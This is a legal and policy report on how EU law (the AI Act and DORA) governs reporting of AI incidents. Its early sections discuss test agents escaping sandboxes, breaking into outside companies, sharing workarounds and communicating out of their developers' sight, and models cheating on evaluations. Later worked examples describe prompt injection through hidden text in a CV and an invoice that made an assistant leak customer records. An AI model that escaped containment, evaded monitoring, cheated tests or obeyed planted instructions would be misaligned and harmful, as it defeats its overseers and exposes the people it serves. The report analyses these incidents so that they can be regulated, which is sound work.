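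The AI Office will learn of some testing incidents later anyway, because a signatory of the Code would find it hard to leave an escape out of an honest Model Report. But that report could come months after the incident, and a developer doesn't have to submit one for a model it never releases.

### The case for leaving research outside the law

The exemption has a sensible purpose, and narrowing it would affect others besides OpenAI. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act already reaches some academics by accident. AI researchers often publish their models and code alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and could be liable under the Act for doing so, even though the EU's lawmakers promised in Recital 25 not to interfere with scientific research. A university group has no compliance department, so a duty to report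 every test that goes wrong could deter it from running the test.

Companies might respond in the same way. A developer learns what a model can do by giving it dangerous tasks under controlled conditions, sometimes with the safeguards off. If every surprise in such a test leads to a report and then an investigation, the company can reduce its legal risk by testing less. Arnold and Llerena, who want wider reporting, accept that badly designed rules can have this effect. They propose also setting minimum standards for risk assessment, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by not looking for risks.

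The academic objection is much weaker for the models that Article 55 covers, because very few universities could afford to train one. Legislators could require reports of escapes by these models and keep the exemption for everyone else. The objection that companies would test less is harder to answer, because the tests that matter most are run by the few developers of such models.

A test is also different from its effects on outsiders. OpenAI's experiment affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. A manufacturer can test a new aircraft without a passenger licence, but it cannot treat a crash on someone else's land as a private research result.

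### How much harm makes an incident serious?

Even if the Act applies to a test, the incident still has to be serious, meaning it led to one of the harms the Act lists. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms in that list are vague or undefined, and industry has criticised them for that. "Serious harm to property" could mean a destroyed building or a week of lost work for a company's security team. The definition leaves out near misses.

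| Incident | What is publicly known about harm | Listed harm that might apply | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Break-in at an outside company; agents took passwords and access keys | Serious harm to property; breach of data-protection law | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests | Break-ins at three outside companies | The same two | Briefing before publication; formal report unconfirmed |
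| German wiki | Two months' use of someone else's site; no measurable damage | Harm to property, at a stretch | Yes, according to the Commission; no, according to Euractiv |
| RubyGems | Researchers allege an attempted attack; OpenAI says the tasks were harmless | Probably none | None by 18 September |

The AI Act's list includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and the protection of personal data is one of those rights. HSF Kramer argues that the duty to report a personal data breach is the same whether or not the attacker is human. If an agent copies a file of customers' names, the company that held the file may have to tell its data-protection authority, and the agent's developer may have a serious incident under the AI Act. It is less certain that a developer "infringes" data-protection law when its agent does something the developer did not intend.

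A signatory of the Code would find it hard to argue that the Hugging Face break-in falls outside the Code's separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches. The wiki incident is harder to classify. The agents used the site without permission but stole nothing, and The Next Web points out that unintended behaviour with no concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. OpenAI still appears to have filed a report, perhaps because it concluded that the incident was serious, or just because it thought filing was wise after two weeks of bad publicity.

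Each post on the wiki was trivial, but the large number of them was evidence that many agents had found a way to communicate outside their developer's control and had kept it up for two months. The Act's definition is based on damage, so it doesn't take into account what an event reveals about the model.

### What the AI Office asked the companies

The AI Office's requests of 24 August were headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and links the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. So the exercise was broader than an inquiry into two companies, and some recipients had probably had no incident.

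Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the questions put to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was also working on the incidents with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

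*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of the article, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or a separate set.

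The Commission has not published its reasons for finding the documents insufficient, but the questions it asked in the autumn suggest what was missing. OpenAI and Anthropic had to tell the AI Office about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices. The Commission's scientific advisers contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October, according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A company that discloses voluntarily chooses which incidents to describe, so by asking for all of them the Office could find out whether the published cases were the only ones.

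A formal request also puts more pressure on the company to be accurate, because the fines for misleading replies don't apply to a blog post or a voluntary briefing. This matters in the RubyGems case, where the researchers and OpenAI disagree about what the agents tried to do and OpenAI holds most of the records.

Besides past incidents, the Commission's autumn questions covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If that is true, companies will miss more incidents, and even those that fully intend to comply with a duty to report serious incidents will report fewer of them.

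By 6 December the Commission had replies from both companies and was "currently assessing" them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could begin as early as that month. An investigation would force the Commission to take a position on the research exemption, because either company could argue that the Act never applied to its tests. If the Commission then imposed a fine, the company could take the question to the EU's courts.

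Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also signed by several researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories want the Commission's information requests to lead, where necessary, to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The incidents of 2026 support their argument, because OpenAI's own monitoring did not catch the agents on the wiki, and independent researchers drew attention to RubyGems.

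### Should developers have to report near misses?

Arnold and Llerena make the fullest case for reporting incidents whether or not they cause harm. They wrote mainly about American law, which has a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report the same four categories of "critical safety incidents". Three require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face breach arguably fits none of the four.

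They object that such rules require developers to know too much before reporting. A developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceiving it, or whether an incident points to a greater danger, until somebody has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. A rule that requires reports only after mass casualties has a similar flaw, since governments will hear about those anyway.

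Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if no harm followed. They would also let regulators revise the list, because events that are alarming at first may become routine.

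The history of the Hugging Face breach supports them. Before the break-in, OpenAI found the agents' message board and the sandbox workarounds they had shared on it. At that point there was no victim and no listed harm, so neither the Act nor the Code clearly required an incident report. A report might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI already knew about the problem and had tried to fix it. But the AI Office could have asked how OpenAI knew the fix had worked, and could have warned other developers to check their test environments.

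European aviation law shows that a duty of this kind can work on a large scale. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, normally within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. A separate regulation lists the types of event, so a pilot does not have to decide what "serious" means. The law also limits the use of reports to punish the people who make them, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. The comparison is imperfect because aviation authorities can draw on decades of accidents to judge which near misses matter, and they receive reports from many thousands of professionals. The AI Office depends on a handful of companies with a commercial interest in its conclusions.

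The main drawback of reporting near misses is the volume of reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If cheating on a test counts as a near miss, developers could have to file reports constantly. A company that runs a million agent tasks a day and finds something odd in one of every 100,000 would have to write ten reports a day. The AI Office's small evaluation unit could easily overlook an important report among so many.

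Küsters describes the same difficulty inside OpenAI. Some of the models' written reasoning apparently showed that they recognised their actions as illegitimate, so an investigator who read the right passage could have spotted the problem. But a warning sign that turns up across millions of runs does little to alert staff, who first noticed the problem through an outage. Sending the same weak signals to the regulator would not make them easier to interpret.

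Reporting also takes time when a company has little to spare, because the people who understand a breach are usually busy trying to stop it in the first days. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest sending a brief notice first and the details once the company has dealt with the incident or when officials ask for them. Many less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and companies could combine and anonymise some of them. This would reduce the work for companies and regulators, but it would also make it harder for regulators to trace a pattern to a particular model.

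Companies that disclose a lot may also fare worse than companies that disclose little. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before the public knew, and both now face possible investigations. A competitor with weaker monitoring might have had similar incidents without noticing. Arnold and Llerena raise this problem with voluntary systems, and see it as a reason to require the same minimum from everyone. But a mandatory rule only partly helps, because a company that does not look for escapes will have none to report.

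These drawbacks are a better reason to keep the list of reportable near misses short than to have no list. It could include agents leaving a closed test environment or entering someone else's systems without permission, which are easier to identify than "deception" and much rarer than cheating on a test. Such a list would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three companies in Anthropic's case, and also the message board if an agent had already left the sandbox. It would probably have covered the wiki too, unless OpenAI had deliberately given those agents internet access and permission to post. Ordinary misbehaviour inside a test could wait for the regular reports that signatories of the Code already send.

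The content of European reports needs less work. Arnold and Llerena complain that American state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Such a report would not have to say how hard the sandbox was to escape, how the company noticed, how long that took, or whether there had been similar incidents before. The Code already calls for much more. In the EU, the main uncertainty is over which events a company must report.

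Küsters wants the Commission to settle how companies should report serious incidents that occur in pre-release testing, and suggests doing so through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism. Any of these would be quicker than new legislation, and developers could start using a clear list within months. But the Code is voluntary, and guidance cannot change the Act's definition of a serious incident or remove an exemption from the Act. Lagodinsky told MLex that "the AI Act would need to be updated" if the exemption turns out to cover models that escape from tests.

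## What must providers and users of high-risk AI systems report?

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to a national authority within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must alert the provider. But the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so in practice nobody will have to file these reports before 2 December 2027. Banks and other firms that already report incidents under an equivalent EU law will have to file AI Act reports only for infringements of fundamental rights.

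The Act recognises two groups of high-risk system. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by those laws, such as a lift, or is itself such a product.

### When the duty starts

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Its formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The high-risk requirements were delayed because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August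 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products.

Article 73 keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments skip from Article 72 to Article 75. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still shows the August 2026 date. However, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the two later dates for the reporting duty.

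The central bank is right about the practical effect. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which sets the test for whether a system is high-risk. Article 111 leads to the same result. It applies the Act to high-risk systems on the market before the postponed date, including all those on the market today, only if their design changes significantly from that date on.

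This exemption could keep some systems outside the reporting duty for years. If the German bank in the earlier example puts its loan-scoring tool into service in November 2027 and does not change its design, it will not have to file an Article 73 report on the tool. A vendor can keep selling new copies of an old product if it lawfully sold at least one copy before the cutoff date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

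The exemption may also discourage a provider that finds a deep weakness in an old system from redesigning it, because a significant change would bring the system under the Act.

### Which incidents are serious

The Act lists the harms that make an incident serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, explains them in the most detail. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance, then took comments on the draft until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. Latvijas Banka's page, which takes account of the July amendments, still lists a draft. Some of the draft's examples are blank, and the Commission may change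 the rest.

| Harm | How the draft interprets it | Report due, at the latest |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No further explanation | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | Includes life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital and serious psychological illness | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes damage that requires rebuilding, and the loss of essential records that nobody can reconstruct | 2 days |
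| Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that prevents its intended use and exceeds 5 percent of the purchase price | 15 days |

The two-day deadline also applies to any serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states.

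The Commission's interpretation of the fundamental-rights category is narrower than the Act's wording. The Act attaches the word "serious" to the other harms but not to this one, and it does not mention scale. The Commission argues that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that require no action. The concern is reasonable, but guidance cannot amend the Act, and a court could decide that a grave infringement against one person must be reported.

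Harm can be reportable even if the AI system causes it only indirectly. The European Commission proposes asking whether the harm would have happened without the incident or malfunction. If an AI tool misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, the tool has indirectly harmed the patient. The same applies when a bank employee refuses a loan because of a wrong AI credit score, but a single wrongful refusal would probably not be reportable because it would not interfere with rights on a large scale.

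The draft also limits what providers must report. Harm counts only if the system was being used for its intended purpose or misused in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen, so harm from unexpected use or unexpected user mistakes is excluded.

### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law, in each member state where the incident occurred. A provider whose tool fails in ten member states may therefore have to file ten reports. If the provider does not know where the incident occurred, the Commission's draft uses the deployer's place of business.

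The deadlines in the table are upper limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which reproduces the amended Act, the provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The upper limit runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, so a provider that is still looking for the cause on day 15 has to file anyway. It can send an incomplete report and add the rest later. The draft recommends doing this when a provider cannot tell within two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible.

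The deployer often sees the harm first. Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties, including the report and the investigation. The Omnibus postponed Article 26 but not Article 73, so the deployer's duty formally starts on the later dates.

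A business that cannot reach its provider, for instance over a weekend, may therefore have to investigate a model whose training data and inner workings it has never seen.

Once a report arrives, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a recall. It must tell the Commission about every serious incident, even if it takes no action. If an incident involves fundamental rights, the authority also informs the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality commission.

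### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include software updates, new configurations, overwritten training data and edited log files.

This rule can conflict with good security practice. Engineers who find that someone has corrupted a system's training data will want to delete the bad records and retrain the model at once, which would remove the best evidence of what happened. They should first save a complete copy of the model, the data and the logs.

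Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission, so engineers could start repairs the same day if the provider sent a short initial report within hours of the discovery. The article also covers only changes made as part of an investigation, so a company is arguably free to shut out an attacker immediately. The draft would extend the rule to any change that could impair the authorities' assessment. A final version should specify whether that includes emergency measures during an attack.

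### When a successful attack is a serious incident

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It names several kinds of attack specific to AI. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts a ready-made component that the developer builds on. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a finished model err, such as a photograph with small changes that cause a face-recognition system to name the wrong person. Confidentiality attacks extract information that the system should not reveal.

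Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so an exam-scoring tool may need less protection than a system that controls a power grid. Article 15 does not require reporting. An attack can defeat the required protections without causing a serious incident, as two cases with the same product show.

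Suppose a software company releases a new CV-ranking tool in January 2028. A former contractor has secretly altered the training data so that the tool marks down women. On Monday 6 March, an employer tells the company that its shortlists contain almost no women, and the company finds the same pattern among several thousand applicants. This is a serious incident because the tool has malfunctioned and employers relying on it have discriminated against women on a large scale, in breach of EU equal-treatment law. It counts even though recruiters made the final decisions, because a malfunction that leads to the breach indirectly is enough.

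The company has to report as soon as it thinks the tool is the likely cause, and by Tuesday 21 March at the latest. If employers in three or more member states used the tool, the incident could also be a widespread infringement, in which case the report would be due by Wednesday 8 March.

In the other case, an applicant hides a line of white text in her CV that instructs the tool to rank her first. The tool does so, and she gets an interview before a recruiter notices the text. The company should probably improve its defences under Article 15. But nobody has died or been injured, no property has been damaged, and the employer has not discriminated against anyone on a prohibited ground. The company therefore does not have to report the incident under Article 73, even if it finds that a hundred other applicants have done the same.

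None of the draft's examples involves an attacker, so a provider might argue that the contractor, not the tool, caused the discrimination. That argument is hard to defend under the Commission's test, because the employers would not have rejected those women if the tool had worked properly. The employers were also using it for its intended purpose.

The hidden text might still lead to a report under another law. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. This duty can apply before an exploited vulnerability has caused any of the harms listed in the AI Act. The Commission has promised to explain how the two laws' reporting duties interact.

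### Systems that the AI Office supervises alone

A provider will send its Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of the national authorities if it, or another company in its group, also made the system's underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Omnibus makes the Office the only supervisor of such systems.

An employer that uses such a system, for instance to rank CVs, remains under national supervision unless it belongs to the provider's group.

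Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even if one company made both the model and the system:

- AI connected with products under the laws in Annex I
- AI for critical infrastructure
- AI for the administration of justice
- AI that law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions provide, where the Act already gives supervision to a specialised authority

The deadlines and the duty to investigate are the same, and a single report replaces what could be ten or twenty. But the European Union only requires the Office to inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a tool from a company in Ireland discriminates against job applicants in Spain, the Office only has to inform the Irish authority. The Spanish authority may have to rely on the employer for the information, or on the Office choosing to share it.

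A developer of a model with systemic risk could have to send the Office two reports about one event, one on the system under Article 73 and one on the model under Article 55. The deadlines may differ because the period under the Code of Practice starts when the company learns that its model was involved, while the Article 73 periods start when it learns of the incident. The system report can therefore be due while the company is still working out what the model did.

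The Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, seal its records and order it to preserve data and documents. It can also fine the company for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to it, which would include failing to report.

### Financial firms and others with an existing duty

Article 73(9) is meant to prevent double reporting. If the provider of an Annex III system is already subject to an EU law with equivalent reporting duties, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission treats DORA as such a law.

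The German bank that built its own loan-scoring tool would benefit from this rule. If an attack shuts the tool down for two days, the bank only has to consider whether it must report under DORA. But if the tool has been rejecting most applicants from minority neighbourhoods because it uses their postcodes, the bank must file a report under the AI Act. Its financial supervisor would normally receive that report too, because the Act makes financial supervisors responsible for high-risk systems directly connected with financial services.

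Whether the limit applies depends on who the provider is. A software company that sells a scoring tool to banks is usually not a financial entity under DORA, so it would have to report all the listed harms. The draft describes certain credit and insurance systems as if they were themselves financial entities, which might suggest that the limit applies whoever sells them, but the wording of Article 73(9) does not support that interpretation.

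Some incidents at financial firms will not have to be reported under either law. In the earlier example, a fraudster's doctored payslip made the bank's tool hand over other customers' records. If the tool exposes 40 customers, the leak may be too small to count as a major incident under DORA or as a large-scale infringement of fundamental rights. The bank may still have to notify the data-protection authority, but that authority is mainly concerned with the personal data. Financial supervisors may not learn that applicants can take control of the tool through the documents they submit, and other banks may be using similar tools.

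Physical and psychological harm could also go unreported. DORA covers technology failures at financial firms and their effects on services, clients and data. If an insurer's pricing tool wrongly denies health cover to someone who then goes without treatment and becomes seriously ill, an ordinary provider might have to report serious harm to health. The insurer would have to report it under the AI Act only if the incident also infringed fundamental rights, and DORA might not cover it.

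Similar limits apply outside finance. Makers of medical devices report only fundamental-rights infringements under the AI Act, because separate rules cover injuries. The draft takes the same approach to AI for energy, water and transport, where operators already report disruptions under other EU laws. But elsewhere it treats an irreversible disruption reported under those laws as a serious incident for the AI system's provider too. The two passages are compatible if the limit covers only providers that have an equivalent reporting duty of their own, as Article 73(9) requires. A provider without such a duty would then have two days to report an irreversible disruption, such as the destruction of a substation by its software.

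The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which Article 73 applies directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

From 2 December 2027, public bodies and certain businesses, including banks that use credit-scoring tools, must assess how an Annex III system could affect fundamental rights before deploying it, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. If a bank later reports that its tool has discriminated against applicants, the authority will be able to check whether the bank had identified that risk and what it had planned to do about it.

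## What must banks, payment firms and investment firms report?

Under DORA, a financial firm must notify its competent authority of a major ICT-related incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. Two more reports follow, the first within 72 hours. The rules have no special category for AI. An AI system counts as a technology asset, so a firm reports its failure or compromise as it would for a database or a payment server. A firm can also voluntarily warn its authority about a serious threat that has not yet caused an incident.

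### How AI fits into DORA

An ICT-related incident is an unplanned event, or series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. According to Springlex's *Article 19 Reporting of major ICT-related incidents*, an incident is major if it has a high adverse impact on the systems that support a "critical or important function". Roughly, this is a function whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with its licence. For a payment firm, making payments is one such function.

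These rules apply whatever technology is involved. Article 8 of DORA requires firms to keep an inventory of their technology assets, map how they depend on one another, and update the inventory after every major change. In their July statement, the European Supervisory Authorities recommended including AI components in the inventory. A firm that connects a chatbot to its customer accounts should therefore record the connection as well as the chatbot, because the connection determines how much damage the chatbot can do.

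An AI failure can be a major incident even if nobody attacked the system. Suppose a bank updates its fraud-detection model, and the new version wrongly blocks 12 percent of a normal day's card payments over three hours. The bank would have to report this. Article 23 of DORA extends the reporting rules for banks and payment firms to operational problems with payments, even if nobody has compromised a system's security.

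The reporting duty is less clear when an AI system simply gives bad answers. An investment firm's AI adviser might recommend unsuitable funds to some clients even though the software is running normally and nobody has tampered with the data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets the detailed test for major incidents, describes a loss of data integrity as an unauthorised modification that makes data inaccurate or incomplete. Poisoned training data would fit that description, but a model that was poor from the start probably would not. The firm might then have to deal with the bad advice only under investor-protection rules.

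### From the firm to EBA or ESMA

Each firm reports to one competent authority, even if several national bodies supervise it. A payment firm in Ireland, for example, uses the online portal described in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Major ICT-related Incidents and Significant Cyber Threats under DORA*. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks, but they still report to a national authority, which must immediately forward the report to the ECB. A member state can also require firms to send a copy to its national cyber response team.

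The competent authority then passes the details to EBA for banks and payment firms, or to ESMA for investment firms and other securities businesses. It also informs national cybersecurity bodies and, for incidents at banks and payment firms, the ECB. EBA or ESMA works with the ECB to assess whether supervisors in other countries need to know, for example because the incident began there or affected many customers there. Those supervisors receive the same information as the firm's own authority, without anonymisation.

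DORA does not list the AI Office as a recipient of reports. If one general-purpose model caused problems at several banks, the financial supervisors would hear about it within days, but the AI Office might have to learn of it from the model's provider.

Springlex's *Article 46 Competent authorities* reproduces the article that assigns each type of firm to a supervisor. The firms that report directly to ESMA are mainly:

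- credit rating agencies
- trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades
- securitisation repositories, which keep records of loans that banks have packaged and sold to investors
- some data reporting service providers, which publish trades or report them to regulators
- administrators of certain critical benchmarks, such as the Euribor interest rate

Investment firms, fund managers and stock exchanges generally report to a national authority.

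The reporting route may change under a second part of the Digital Omnibus, separate from the AI Act amendments of July, though the EU had not amended DORA's reporting rules by early December 2026. The European Commission proposed one EU-wide entry point for reports under several laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want an entry point in each country instead, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the member states can negotiate only after that.

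A June draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would change where firms send DORA reports and voluntary threat notices, but not the deadlines or the definition of a major incident. The change would apply no earlier than 18 months after the new law takes effect. The draft would also have ENISA compare the thresholds in different laws and suggest ways to harmonise them. Until someone acts on those suggestions, firms would still have to classify each incident separately under each law. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* makes the same point about the Commission's version.

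### When an incident is major

A firm first checks whether the incident affected critical services. An incident meets this test if it affected a financial service that requires a licence or systems that support a critical or important function, or if someone gained malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems. If none of these applies, the incident is not major, however expensive it was.

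If critical services were affected, the firm applies six thresholds. A threshold is met if any condition in its row is true.

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10 percent of the clients using the service; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30 percent of the financial counterparts involved in the service; more than 10 percent of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterpart that the firm has identified as especially relevant |
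| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business |
| Duration and downtime | An incident longer than 24 hours; or more than 2 hours of downtime in a technology service that supports a critical or important function |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states |
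| Data losses | Harm to data that affects the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements; or successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may result in data losses |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000, or likely to exceed that amount |

The incident is major if it meets at least two thresholds, or if it involves malicious and unauthorised access that may result in data losses. The European Commission explains that intrusions can have serious consequences that are not visible at first, and that an intruder at one firm may endanger others. A firm that finds an intruder in its payment system must therefore report it even if the firm cannot yet show that the intruder took anything.

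A firm must also treat smaller incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test. It must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest firms are exempt. This rule matters for AI systems because one weakness can cause many small failures. For example, an assistant that leaks 10 records in March and 15 in May, after two differently worded attacks, may have the same fault both times.

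### The deadlines

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines and contents of the three reports. The firm must submit the initial notification as early as possible, and no later than four hours after it classifies the incident as major or 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident, whichever comes first. If the firm classifies the incident as major after those 24 hours have passed, it has four hours from the classification.

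The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed. The firm must update it without undue delay, and in any case once normal activities have resumed. The final report is due within one month of the intermediate report or its latest update. A firm that cannot meet a deadline must tell its authority before the deadline passes and explain why.

If a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, the firm may submit the report by noon on the next working day. For the first two reports, this extension does not apply to banks, trading venues, central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers to guarantee trades) or other firms that EU cybersecurity law classes as essential or important. A competent authority can also withdraw it from other firms that are significant to the financial system.

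The regulation does not limit how long a firm may take to classify an incident. A firm could investigate a suspicious chatbot conversation for a week, decide that it was a major incident, and still report on time four hours later. This helps when engineers have to read thousands of conversations to find out what an AI system disclosed, but a firm could also abuse it to put off an unwelcome decision. The initial notification includes the time of detection, so the authority can see a long delay and ask about it.

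### An example: hidden text in an invoice

A hypothetical payment firm in Dublin has 400,000 customers and uses an AI assistant to handle disputed payments. The assistant reads documents customers upload and can look up any account in the database the firm uses to make payments. On Tuesday 12 January 2027 at 9 pm, a fraudster with an ordinary customer account uploads an invoice that contains instructions in white text. The assistant follows them, and over the next three days it sends the fraudster the names, account numbers and recent payments of 6,200 customers, including 140 in Belgium.

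At 3 pm on Friday 15 January, an employee notices other people's account numbers in one of the assistant's replies. The firm switches the assistant off at 4 pm and starts reading the logs.

The incident affected critical services because the records came from a database that supports the firm's payment services, which require a licence. The firm therefore checks the thresholds next.

| Criterion | Facts | Threshold met? |
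|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | 6,200 customers, or about 1.6 percent; no payments delayed or altered | No |
| Reputation | No media coverage and no series of complaints so far | Not yet |
| Duration and downtime | 67 hours from the first disclosure until the firm switched the assistant off | Yes |
| Geographical spread | Customers in Ireland and Belgium | Arguably, though only 140 are in Belgium |
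| Data losses | A fraudster obtained confidential records | Probably |
| Economic impact | Estimated costs of €120,000 | Yes |

The incident is major because it clearly meets at least two thresholds, duration and economic impact. The firm's loss estimate consists of €60,000 for outside investigators and lawyers, €15,000 for overtime, and €45,000 for contacting and compensating customers. The firm must leave out the €80,000 it plans to spend on better safeguards, because improvements after an incident do not count as losses.

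The 10 percent threshold refers to clients who use the affected service, and it is debatable which customers that includes. All 400,000 account holders are the more sensible group to count, because a customer could lose data without ever having used the assistant. If the firm counted only the 50,000 customers who had used the assistant, the 6,200 affected would be 12.4 percent, and the incident would meet this threshold too.

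The data-loss threshold is harder to apply because it depends on whether the fraudster gained "unauthorised access" to the firm's systems. He logged in with his own account and uploaded a type of file that the firm accepts, and the assistant had permission to open every record it opened. But nobody had authorised the fraudster to see those records, and he got them by giving commands to the firm's software. Hiding instructions for an AI assistant is similar to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website runs them with its own permissions. Few security specialists would deny that SQL injection involves unauthorised access.

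The Dublin firm does not need to settle this question, because it meets two other thresholds. But the answer could determine whether a smaller leak must be reported, such as the 40 customer records in the example of the German bank's loan-scoring tool. If the doctored payslip counts as malicious and unauthorised access to a system supporting a critical function, the bank has to report the leak despite the small number of records. A firm that is unsure would be safer reporting, since it can later reclassify the incident as non-major.

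The payment firm finishes its assessment at 9 pm on Friday and classifies the incident as major. A bank would have to notify its authority within four hours, by 1 am on Saturday, because that is earlier than the 24-hour limit of 3 pm that day. The payment firm can wait until noon on Monday 18 January, unless the Central Bank of Ireland has withdrawn the firm's weekend concession.

The firm decides not to wait and files at 9 am on Saturday, so its intermediate report is due by 9 am on Tuesday 19 January. On Friday 5 February, the firm brings back a version of the assistant that can open only the account of the customer it is talking to, and sends an updated intermediate report the same day. The final report is due by 5 March.

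The leak is also a personal data breach, which the firm must normally report to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, in this case by 3 pm on Monday 18 January. DORA does not replace that duty. If a major incident affects customers' financial interests, DORA also requires the firm to tell them without undue delay and explain what it has done to protect them. A warning would be useful here because a fraudster who knows a customer's recent payments can pose convincingly as the firm.

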